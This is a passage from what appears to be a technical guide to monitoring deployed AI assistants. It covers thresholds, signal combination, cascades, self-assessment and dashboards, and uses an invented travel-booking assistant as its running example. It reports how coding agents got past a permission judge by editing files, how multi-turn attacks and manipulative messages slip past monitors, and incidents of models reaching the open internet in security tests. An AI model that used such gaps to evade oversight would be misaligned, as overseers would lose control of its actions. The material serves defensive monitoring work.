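The assistant can't be trusted to settle such questions itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. It also reports that the model got past checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

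*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, reported much worse figures. It used 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the level of risk or the permitted targets were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions that followed. Many of these never reached the judge, because the fixed rules allow file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the judge evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

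The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they do indicate where the system is weak. When the usual command wasn't available, the coding assistants often got the same effect by editing a file. A travel company would have a similar gap if it checked every cancellation but let the assistant edit booking records freely.

People may be worse than the monitor at stopping dangerous actions. In a study described in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. They stopped 143 of these requests (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught only 6 that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still,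 users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with people approving them without checking carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and a model graded the harm.

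### Facts the monitor lacks

The harm in the invented turn 4 depends on the fare being non-refundable, which the traveller's messages and the booking request might not mention. A judge that reads only messages and tool calls, as Anthropic's does, could miss this. If the request contained a flight number instead of a date, the judge also couldn't tell that the flight was on Saturday.

The travel company can give the judge the facts it needs without exposing it to planted instructions. The application could look up the date, price and refund terms in the booking system and pass on only those fields. Anthropic made similar changes, such as telling its judge whether code is about to go to a public or a private location. This added context was the main change Anthropic made after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell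 from 12% to 7%.

A log doesn't record all of an action's effects. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades in its million tool calls were real or simulated, and it couldn't link separate calls into sessions. The travel company's log would show a successful booking, but not that the hotel reservation no longer matches it or that the traveller will miss an event. Bookings with the same risk score can therefore have very different consequences.

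Only the traveller knows some of these facts, which is another reason to ask for confirmation before a non-refundable booking. The application should take the date, price and refund terms it shows from the booking request and the booking system, because a summary written by the assistant could give the date as Sunday when the request is for Saturday. It should also ask rarely, because people may catch fewer dangerous requests after answering many prompts. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous requests early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

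## Setting thresholds and combining signals

A monitor could block the Saturday booking in the invented turn 4, ask the traveller to confirm it, pass it to an employee or only record it. A wrong flag has different consequences for each response, so each needs its own threshold. A builder should choose the response first and then work out how likely a problem must be to justify it.

### From the response to the threshold

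Let p be the probability that a turn is bad, C the cost of responding to a good turn, and B the net saving from responding to a bad one. Responding beats doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + B).

In the invented example, suppose a wrong non-refundable booking costs 60 euros. Asking the traveller to confirm costs 50 cents in delay and annoyance, and half of travellers would notice the mistake. Having an employee check the booking costs 4 euros per case and catches 90% of mistakes. Blocking the booking prevents every loss but costs 10 euros in lost business if the booking was right.

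| Response | C | B | Better than nothing when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the traveller | €0.50 | €29.50 | 1.7% |
| Send to an employee | €4 | €50 | 7.4% |
| Block | €10 | €60 | 14.3% |

Recording a score costs almost nothing, so the monitor should do that for every turn.

More than one response can be worthwhile at the same probability, and the best one has the highest expected saving, p × B − (1 − p) × C. With these figures, asking is best between 1.7% and 14.6%, involving an employee is best between 14.6% and 37.5%, and blocking is best above that. When the monitor in the 10,000-turn example flags a turn, there is a 6.6% chance of a problem, which justifies asking the traveller a question but neither of the other responses.

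The formula takes a probability, but a raw score usually isn't one. The builder can sort labelled turns by score, calculate the share of bad turns near each score, and set the threshold where that share passes 1.7%. If bad turns are more or less common in the labelled set than in live traffic, the builder has to correct for the difference.

The severity of an action belongs in B. If the fare were refundable and a mistake cost only 2 euros, the threshold for asking would rise from 1.7% to 50%, even though the chance of a mistake would stay the same.

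Thresholds are hardest to set when false alarms and missed detections both have serious consequences. Anthropic notes that security professionals routinely develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and that context such as who is doing the work separates legitimate from harmful cases. A monitor often lacks that context. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so its classifiers can block a harmless prompt that isn't clearly safe.

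A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons had the opposite balance of errors in tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it missed 5.2% of the harmful queries and raised no false flags. The true false-flag rate may still be above zero. For example, if a classifier raised no false flags in a test on 300 harmless chats, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

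A lower threshold can make a monitor look better simply because it raises more flags, so monitors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this for 38 ways of detecting harm from the activations of 15 models. They worked no better than using the models' own behaviour, such as refusing a request, as the signal. A company should make this comparison before it pays for access to activations.

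### How false flags add up

If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 5% per turn and its errors are independent, it will flag 64% of 20-turn conversations in which every turn is good (1 − 0.95²⁰). To keep that figure at 5%, the builder would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per turn.

Adding signals raises the chance of a false flag, just as adding turns does. Five signals over 20 turns make 100 checks. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, 63% of conversations with no problems would get at least one flag.

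Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, because the same traveller asks about the same trip, the assistant reads the same documents, and the monitor often rereads the same history. If the monitor gets a fare rule wrong in turn 2, it will probably get it wrong again in turn 3.

Suppose 10% of the travel company's sound conversations concern trips with several stops, and the monitor wrongly flags 32% of their turns but only 2% of the turns in other conversations. The average is still 5%:

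| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in multi-stop trips |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per 20-turn conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Sound conversations with at least one flag | 64% | 40% |
| Sound conversations with at least two flags | 26% | 15% |

Fewer conversations get a flag, but the false flags fall mainly on one group of travellers. Almost every conversation about a multi-stop trip gets at least two flags, and these make up about two thirds of all sound conversations with two or more flags. Waiting for a second flag helps less than the calculation assuming independent flags suggests, because both flags often come from the same mistake. It would be better to fix the misunderstanding or set a separate threshold for these trips.

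A monitor that misses a problem once also tends to miss it again in the same conversation. If a monitor with a recall of 50% had five independent chances to detect a false claim about baggage, it would catch the claim 97% of the time. But if it misses the claim the first time because of the wording, the other four chances may add little. The only reliable way to measure either error rate for whole conversations is to run the monitor on labelled whole conversations.

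### One score or several

The invented conversation shows what can go wrong when a builder combines signals. The scores in this table are also invented and run from 0 to 1. Goal drift is 1 if the assistant violates any current requirement. The table leaves out action risk because it describes how bad a mistake would be, which the threshold already takes into account.

| Turn | Unsupported claims | Goal drift | Context usage | Character drift | Average | Maximum |
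|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The wrong booking in turn 4 has the worst possible drift score, but the turn's other three scores are low, so its average is only 0.29. A turn that scored 0.35 on all four signals would get a worse average. Averaging over the whole conversation gives 0.16, which hides both faults.

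A weighted sum lets some signals count for more, but it doesn't remove the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, no set of weights adding up to 1 would flag both turn 2 and turn 4, because each fault shows up in a different signal and each of those signals would need about half the weight or more. A lower threshold would flag both, but it would also flag turns that have several slightly raised scores and no fault.

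The maximum flags both turns. However, it only makes sense if 0.9 means roughly the same thing for every signal, and it raises more false flags as signals are added. Separate alarms don't need a common scale because each signal has its own threshold and response. They are the best starting point for the travel assistant because its problems need different responses. A violated requirement can stop a payment, while an unsupported claim leads to a correction and a full context window leads to compaction.

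A builder can also require two conditions to be met before the system steps in. *Enmo Safety* (2026) uses text patterns to look for signs such as harmful intent or an attempted jailbreak, and turns them into a risk score from 0 to 4. Innocent phrases such as "kill a process" lower the score unless there are also signs of a jailbreak. The software replaces a reply only if the score reaches the threshold and the reply gives practical help, such as numbered steps, code or quantities. If the model has already refused a worrying question, the software takes no further action.

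Flagging a turn only when two checks both flag it reduces false flags but lowers recall. Two independent checks with false-positive rates of 10% and 5% would both flag only 0.5% of good turns. If their recalls were 90% and 80%, they would both flag 72% of bad turns.

### The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework

Some harm develops over several turns that each look acceptable. For example, a user might ask for a dangerous procedure in small pieces, or collect facts about a person until the facts reveal where that person will be. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Their framework computes three signals after every turn and combines them in a weighted sum.

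The drift signal S₁ is the embedding distance between the intention the user stated at the start and a summary of the current conversation. The framework halves this distance to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

The information signal S₂ tracks what the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. For each one, the software has a list of possible details with a weight for their sensitivity, from 0.05 for public details to 0.35 for restricted ones. The formula is

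S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ,

where wₖ is the total weight of the details revealed about entity k, aₖ is the share of its possible details revealed, and wₖᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible weight. Squaring aₖ makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. Suppose a person has six possible details with a total weight of 1. If the assistant has revealed three with a combined weight of 0.35, S₂ is 0.35 × 0.5², or 0.09. With five details weighing 0.90, it is 0.63.

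The compliance signal S₃ is meant to detect a user gradually wearing down the assistant's refusals. The software marks each reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line to the last six turns and reverses the sign of the slope, so a falling refusal rate gives a higher score. The function σ from the probe formula then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. The paper first codes compliance as 1 and then calls the same variable a refusal indicator, but the formula only works if refusals are coded as 1.

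With the default weights, the combined score is

risk = 0.35 × (S₁ / 2) + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃),

where κ controls how strongly the score reacts to a change in refusals. The default warning level is 0.45.

These weights limit what the score can detect. Suppose the conversation has moved to an unrelated subject, with an embedding distance of 1, and refusals have fallen so sharply that the last term is at its maximum. Together these add 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.375, so the score stays below the warning level unless the assistant has also revealed information. If refusals haven't changed, σ(0) is 0.5, so the formula adds 0.10 even to the score of a quiet conversation.

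Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user turns each. Half contained one of three kinds of attack, and the rest were harmless conversations on matching topics. They repeated the test with paraphrased messages to see whether the methods relied on particular wording. The table shows results on 240 conversations kept out of training, with false-positive rates measured at thresholds chosen for 90% recall.

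| Method | Original: AUC | Original: false-positive rate | Paraphrased: AUC | Paraphrased: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 66.7% | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| Highest drift score alone | 0.55 | 66.7% | 0.62 | 70.8% |
| CRA-Net, a trained model | 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.83 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA, a variant | 0.92 | 29.2% | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge of the whole conversation | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

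The weighted sum is close to chance and would flag two thirds of the harmless conversations. Its AUC also varies widely by type of conversation. On the original conversations, it was nearly perfect for requests split into pieces (0.99) and gradual persuasion (1.00), but far worse than chance for collecting facts about a person (0.16). The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software found more names in them than in the harmful conversations about fictional people.

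Better weights don't fix the method's problems. On a larger set with five kinds of attack, the best combination found in a search gave 95% of the weight to the compliance signal and reached an AUC of 0.78. The compliance signal is also doubtful because it relies on keywords, and in a check on 200 turns, the keyword method agreed with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time.

CRA-Net is a small neural network that takes as input the three signals and five other numbers for each turn, including the length of the reply and the number of newly revealed names. It can learn, for example, that a small rise in drift matters more when information is also accumulating. The DA variant must also learn features that don't indicate the type of attack. This made it less accurate on the original conversations but more robust to paraphrasing.

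Neither version works reliably on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained the models on four kinds of attack and tested them on the fifth, the average AUC was 0.63 for CRA-Net and 0.65 for the variant. On requests split into pieces, both ranked harmful conversations below harmless ones more than half the time.

CRA-Net was also tested on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. The AUC was 0.92, so it still generally ranked attacks above ordinary chats. But the threshold chosen on the artificial conversations didn't transfer, and CRA-Net caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, so some of the AUC may also reflect differences in style.

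The DA variant flagged all of 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 but none at 0.492. All 1,000 scores therefore lie within a range of 0.016, and a routine update to the embedding model could move them across the threshold. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher threshold for production and report that it catches 100% of the artificial attacks, compared with 90% at the lower one. But raising a threshold can't increase recall, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or a target that nobody measured.

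Their general advice to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and then measure recall separately is still good. The travel company could score 1,000 of its own good conversations, choose a threshold that only 10 of them exceed, and check how many labelled bad conversations it catches.

A judge such as GPT-4o mini that reads the whole conversation is a serious alternative to tracking signals at each turn. Mishra and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive for routine use, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. At that price, 10,000 conversations would cost $3, so the delay and the need to send transcripts to another company are stronger objections than the cost. The judge's perfect score still needs confirmation on real attacks, because Llama Guard 3's AUC fell from 0.996 on the artificial conversations to 0.695 on the human-written ones.

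Builders can test how much the conversation history contributes by running the same judge with and without it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) is set up for this comparison, giving its judge either a single message or the whole conversation so far. One of its prompts tells the judge to grade the assistant's action instead of the content of the request.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks every turn, and one that uses more compute checks only the turns the first one flags. In the 10,000-turn example, the first monitor flags 70 bad turns and 990 good ones. Suppose a better monitor then checks these 1,060 turns, confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the good ones. That leaves 63 correct flags and about 20 false ones, so precision rises from 6.6% to 76%.

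If the first monitor uses 1 unit of compute per turn and the second uses 50, the cascade uses 63,000 units, compared with 500,000 for running the second monitor on every turn. The 30 bad turns that the first monitor missed never reach the second. The first monitor's threshold should therefore be low, and the builder should send a random sample of unflagged turns to the second monitor to estimate how many bad turns the first one misses.

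Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks changed in this direction. According to VentureBeat, the first generation of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test. Refusals rose by 0.38%, which wasn't statistically significant, but the compute cost rose by 23.7%. In the next generation, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise more false flags than the old system because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

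Cascades also suit reviews of stored conversations. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for traces such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this scan flagged. The whole search covered 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). If the first scan covered all of them, it flagged about 2%.

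The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate recall, and the review would have missed any incident without the traces that the first scan looked for.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic has used another cheap first check since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude grades each conversation for misuse immediately after it replies. The software adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude answers with:

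- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence explaining the assessment

The user doesn't see any of this. Business Today reports that self-assessment covers a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every model released since Fable 5. It only flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic's real-time safeguards still handle blocking.

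Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the system still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation in memory (the KV cache). It only has to process the new instruction and write a short answer. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports about 10 extra tokens per check and under 2% more compute, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system. The earlier system could block replies, so the two figures are for different levels of protection.

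Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would equal recall only if that classifier were always right.

To see how large the difference could be, suppose 100 conversations are really harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them plus 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment also flags 78 of the 100 conversations the classifier flagged. Between 58 and 78 of those could be really harmful, and self-assessment might also catch some or all of the 20 harmful conversations the classifier missed. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

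If the false-positive rate is measured against the same reference, it has the same weakness. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment detects would count as a false positive. This may matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

The published figures don't include precision, which depends on the base rate. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is high-priority. Among 100,000 conversations, that makes 100 high-priority ones and 99,900 others:

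| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 94 | 6 |
| Other | 999 | 98,901 |

Precision is 94 / 1,093, or about 9%. This calculation assumes that the base rate is right, that 94% is the true recall, and that the 1% rate applies to all the other conversations. Some of those conversations would be harmful but less urgent, so not all of the 999 flags would be wasted. The calculation also counts each conversation once, but self-assessment runs after every reply, so a 1% rate per reply would produce more false flags in long conversations.

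A precision of 9% is acceptable for choosing what to review, especially since reviewers can start with the highest priority scores. It is too low for blocking, because about ten users would lose their reply for every high-priority case. Business Today notes that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation, so even without blocking, a false flag can expose a harmless private conversation to a stranger.

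Flags are more informative when many come from the same customer. At a 1% false-positive rate, a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations would get about 10 flags, so 200 flags would be hard to explain by chance. The flags could still share a harmless cause, such as the customer running a website for crime fiction. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment detected more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse from a single customer in August, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

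The paper also reports a test that left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data. Self-assessment still caught 90% of these cases. This is more encouraging than CRA-Net's results on unfamiliar attacks, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

In self-assessment, Claude grades the conversation after reading all of the user's messages, so a message that gets it to help with something harmful could also lead it to rate the request as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss misuse, particularly when users try to evade it. A separate monitor that reads only part of the conversation would be less exposed to manipulative messages.

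### Rare and serious cases

When a problem is very rare, information about the user can be more useful than a better score. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Claude Sonnet 5 searched the affected chats for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

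The source of the transcripts explained 95% of the flags before anyone had to judge the content. We can infer little about recall from this result.

Signs that a user is in danger are also rare, and the user may die if they are missed. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

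For example, 0.07% of 100,000 users is 70 people. A monitor with a recall of 90% would find 63 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users, it would flag about 100 more people, and the measured rate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 999 people, and only about 6% of all flagged users would be showing these signs.

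Even that precision is high enough for a gentle response. Anthropic shows a banner with crisis helplines when a classifier detects that a user may need support. An unnecessary banner does little harm, so the threshold can be very low. Sending emergency services to someone's home would need much stronger evidence, because a false alarm could frighten the person and reveal private messages.

Distress and misuse also need different responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that Claude can close a conversation as a last resort, after which the user can't send more messages in that thread. Anthropic doesn't allow this when a user may be at imminent risk. If the travel company combined misuse and distress into a single risk score, a traveller who wrote about suicide might be cut off like someone trying to pay with stolen cards.

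## Building and reading the dashboard

A dashboard is a set of screens that show the monitors' scores. Three views are enough for most of the work, and each supports a different decision.

| View | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Why did the monitor flag this? | Correct the reply, undo the action or dismiss the flag |
| One conversation | Where did it go wrong? | What to repair for this user, and which part of the system to fix |
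| All traffic | Is something changing? | Investigate, withdraw a release or leave things alone |

### One turn

To decide what to do about the invented turn 4, an employee needs to see the evidence as well as the goal drift score of 1.00: the booking request with Saturday's date, the requirement "Sunday" with a link to the message that set it, and the refund terms. For turn 2, the view should highlight the sentence about the bag and show the closest passages from the fare rules. It should also show the monitor's version and threshold.

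A category label alone can mislead the employee. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge graded its conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes, of which 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. It had no category for these faults and filed 113 of them under brand voice, so an employee who filtered by category would have looked for problems of tone.

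### One conversation

The conversation view puts turns in rows and signals in columns. For the invented conversation it looks like this, with flags in bold:

| Turn | What happened | Unsupported claims | Goal drift | Context usage | Character drift | Action risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller asks for Saturday; assistant gives the fee | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3% | 0.04 | Low |
| 2 | Traveller raises the limit and drops the aisle seat; assistant offers a Saturday flight "with a checked bag" | **0.90** | 0.00 | 4% | 0.06 | Low |
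| 3 | Traveller asks for Sunday; assistant lists two flights | 0.10 | 0.00 | 5% | 0.05 | Low |
| 4 | Traveller chooses the cheaper one; assistant books Saturday | 0.05 | **1.00** | 6% | 0.05 | **High** |

Turn 1 needs no action. In turn 2, only the claims score is high, so the problem is probably limited to what the assistant stated. The turn view shows which sentence to correct.

The traveller changes the day in turn 3, which has no flags. If the dashboard hid unflagged turns to save space, readers couldn't understand the error in turn 4.

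Goal drift jumps from 0 to 1 in turn 4. Lost text can't be the cause, because context usage is 6% and there has been no compaction. The claims score is low because the confirmation matches the booking. The fix is to add a date check before payment.

The flag from turn 2 is also still open. The unsupported sentence about the bag referred to the Saturday flight, which the assistant then booked. The traveller therefore has the wrong day and may also expect to bring a bag for free. The view should keep showing uncorrected flags at later turns so that an employee can deal with both problems in one message.

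A table of scores can still miss faults that depend on several turns. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The reply may look fine without the list of items in the cart. The researchers suggest giving the judge the cart and other stored facts from before and after each turn, though they haven't tested this. A column of current requirements on the travel company's dashboard would serve the same purpose.

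### Rates and control limits

The traffic view shows the share of turns that each monitor flags, week by week. Each rate needs a confidence interval, because some variation is chance. For a flag rate p among n turns, the usual 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the monitor flags 12% of 10,000 turns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.4% to 12.6%. With 500 turns, perhaps a week's traffic in one language, it runs from 9.2% to 14.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value if all the assumptions held.

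Turns from the same conversation usually aren't independent, which violates one of those assumptions. Suppose the 10,000 turns come from 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, and flags within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The margin then grows from 0.6 to about 1.1 points. A builder can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling. The software draws a random set of whole conversations, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole research papers in the same way, keeping each paper's comparisons together.

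Control limits answer a different question, namely how far a daily rate normally strays from its baseline. A common choice is three standard errors on either side:

limits = baseline ± 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) / n).

With a baseline of 12% and 2,000 turns a day, the limits are 9.8% and 14.2%, so a day at 15% is worth investigating. With 200 turns a day, the limits are 5.1% and 18.9%, so 15% is within the normal range. If weekends or holidays make the rate vary more than this formula allows, the company should set the limits from the variation it saw during a stable period.

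An unchanged rate will cross three-standard-error limits by chance on about 0.27% of days, or roughly once a year. But five signals split by four tasks and five languages make 100 charts, which together would produce a false alarm about every four days. Small groups need weekly or monthly charts, and a single alarm in one of these charts is weak evidence of a real change.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compares a model's current answers with a baseline, which is either a fixed starting point or the previous period. If the flag rate rises by 0.3 points a week for ten weeks, no weekly comparison looks alarming, but a comparison with the fixed baseline shows a rise of 3 points. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when an assistant learns or its users adapt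 to it. It makes sense to plot comparisons with both baselines and to record the reason whenever somebody resets the fixed one.

The framework's comparison also works without a judge. Suppose 60% of the travel assistant's replies used to give information, 25% asked a question, 10% passed the user to an employee and 5% refused. The shares are now 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is (10 + 5 + 5 + 0) / 2 = 10 points. The assistant's behaviour has changed, but someone has to read conversations to find out whether it got worse.

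If a team checks a chart every day, an ordinary 95% interval will eventually miss the true rate by chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) mentions confidence sequences, which are wider than ordinary intervals but are designed to remain valid however often the team checks them.

Human labels can shorten the wait for a reliable alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from a model. In a test where a question-answering model began to receive harder questions partway through, this method shortened the average time to an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

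### Finding out what changed

If the travel company's flag rate rises from 12% to 15% in a month, the first thing to check is whether users are asking for different things.

| Task | Flag rate in both months | Share of turns last month | Share of turns this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight changes | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Refunds | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Overall flag rate | | 12% | 15% |

The overall flag rate can rise even when the rate for each task stays the same. For example, more travellers may ask for refunds after an airline cancels flights, and the monitor flags refund conversations more often than other conversations. A breakdown by task shows this shift. Breakdowns by language and model version can reveal a fault that affects only one group, such as a bad translation of the baggage rules. Monitoring products support these breakdowns, and Langfuse can also store user feedback as scores,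 including indirect signs of dissatisfaction such as retries.

Release markers are vertical lines on the chart that show when something changed. The company should mark changes to the model, the standing instructions, the documents, the tools and the monitor itself. If the flag rate jumps on the day someone edited the judge's prompt, the assistant's behavior may not have changed.

Some changes won't have a marker on the dashboard. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models rarely reveal version identifiers or detailed updates, so a change in behaviour could come from new weights, new safety policies, the serving system or ordinary randomness. To help narrow down the cause, the company can run the same few hundred test conversations every day. If the results shift while its own software and monitor stay the same, the provider has probably changed something. If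 only the live rate shifts, the cause is more likely to be the users or their requests.

### Correcting the flag rate

A flag rate isn't the rate of real problems, because it also includes false flags and leaves out the problems the monitor missed:

flag rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

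*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a flag rate of 12% implies that (12 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 3.3% of turns have a real problem. A flag rate of 15% implies 8.3%, so the 3-percentage-point rise in flags corresponds to a 5-point rise in real problems.

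The same rise could also happen without any change in the assistant's error rate, for example if travellers started asking about fares that the monitor handles badly. If 3.3% of turns are bad in both months but the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 13.1%, the monitor flags 0.70 × 3.3% + 0.131 × 96.7% = 15% of turns. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so the company has to label some recent turns to tell them apart.

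Even with stable error rates, the corrected figure is less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and the false-positive rate. Without their small-sample adjustments, the margin is

1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × f(1 − f)/g + T² × r(1 − r)/b) / (r − f).

F is the flag rate among n turns, and T is the corrected rate. The false-positive rate f is measured on g turns labelled good, and the recall r on b turns labelled bad. With 10,000 turns, a flag rate of 12%, 200 labelled good turns and 100 labelled bad ones, the margin of error on T is 6.8 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 10%.

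Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate. Labelling 2,000 good turns instead of 200 would shrink the margin to 2.4 points, while labelling more bad turns would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten turns of each kind, and using it to decide which kind to label next.

Comparing two months is easier if the monitor's error rates haven't changed, because the same labelling errors affect both estimates and largely cancel out. In this example, the rise in real problems would be 5 points with a margin of about 1.8. Lee and colleagues show that the correction also works with a different mix of good and bad replies, as long as the monitor's errors depend only on whether a reply is good or bad and not, for instance, on which model wrote it.

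In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. One judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The correction for the judge's errors divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A company that switches models should therefore measure the monitor's error rates again on the new model's replies before comparing the two models.

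The correction also fails when the monitor flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none, while a human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The test conversations included unusually many difficult cases, so the gate might miss fewer problems in ordinary traffic, but a flag rate of 0% would still not be evidence of quality.

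The dashboard should show the raw and corrected rates together. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge that flags too many violations. *ScopeBench* therefore reports the violations that software can verify as a lower bound, adds the judge's flags for the main estimate, and includes the corrected rate to show how much the judge's errors matter. The travel company could do the same, starting with a count of bookings whose date differs from the recorded requirement.

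### Comparing two versions on identical traffic

Giving two versions of an assistant the same messages is the cleanest way to compare them, because it rules out differences in what users ask. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, did this with Airbnb's customer support assistant. In the old version, one model chose what to do and wrote the reply. In the new version, a large model chooses what to do and a smaller one writes the reply. Users saw only the old version's replies while the researchers replayed the users' messages through the new one.

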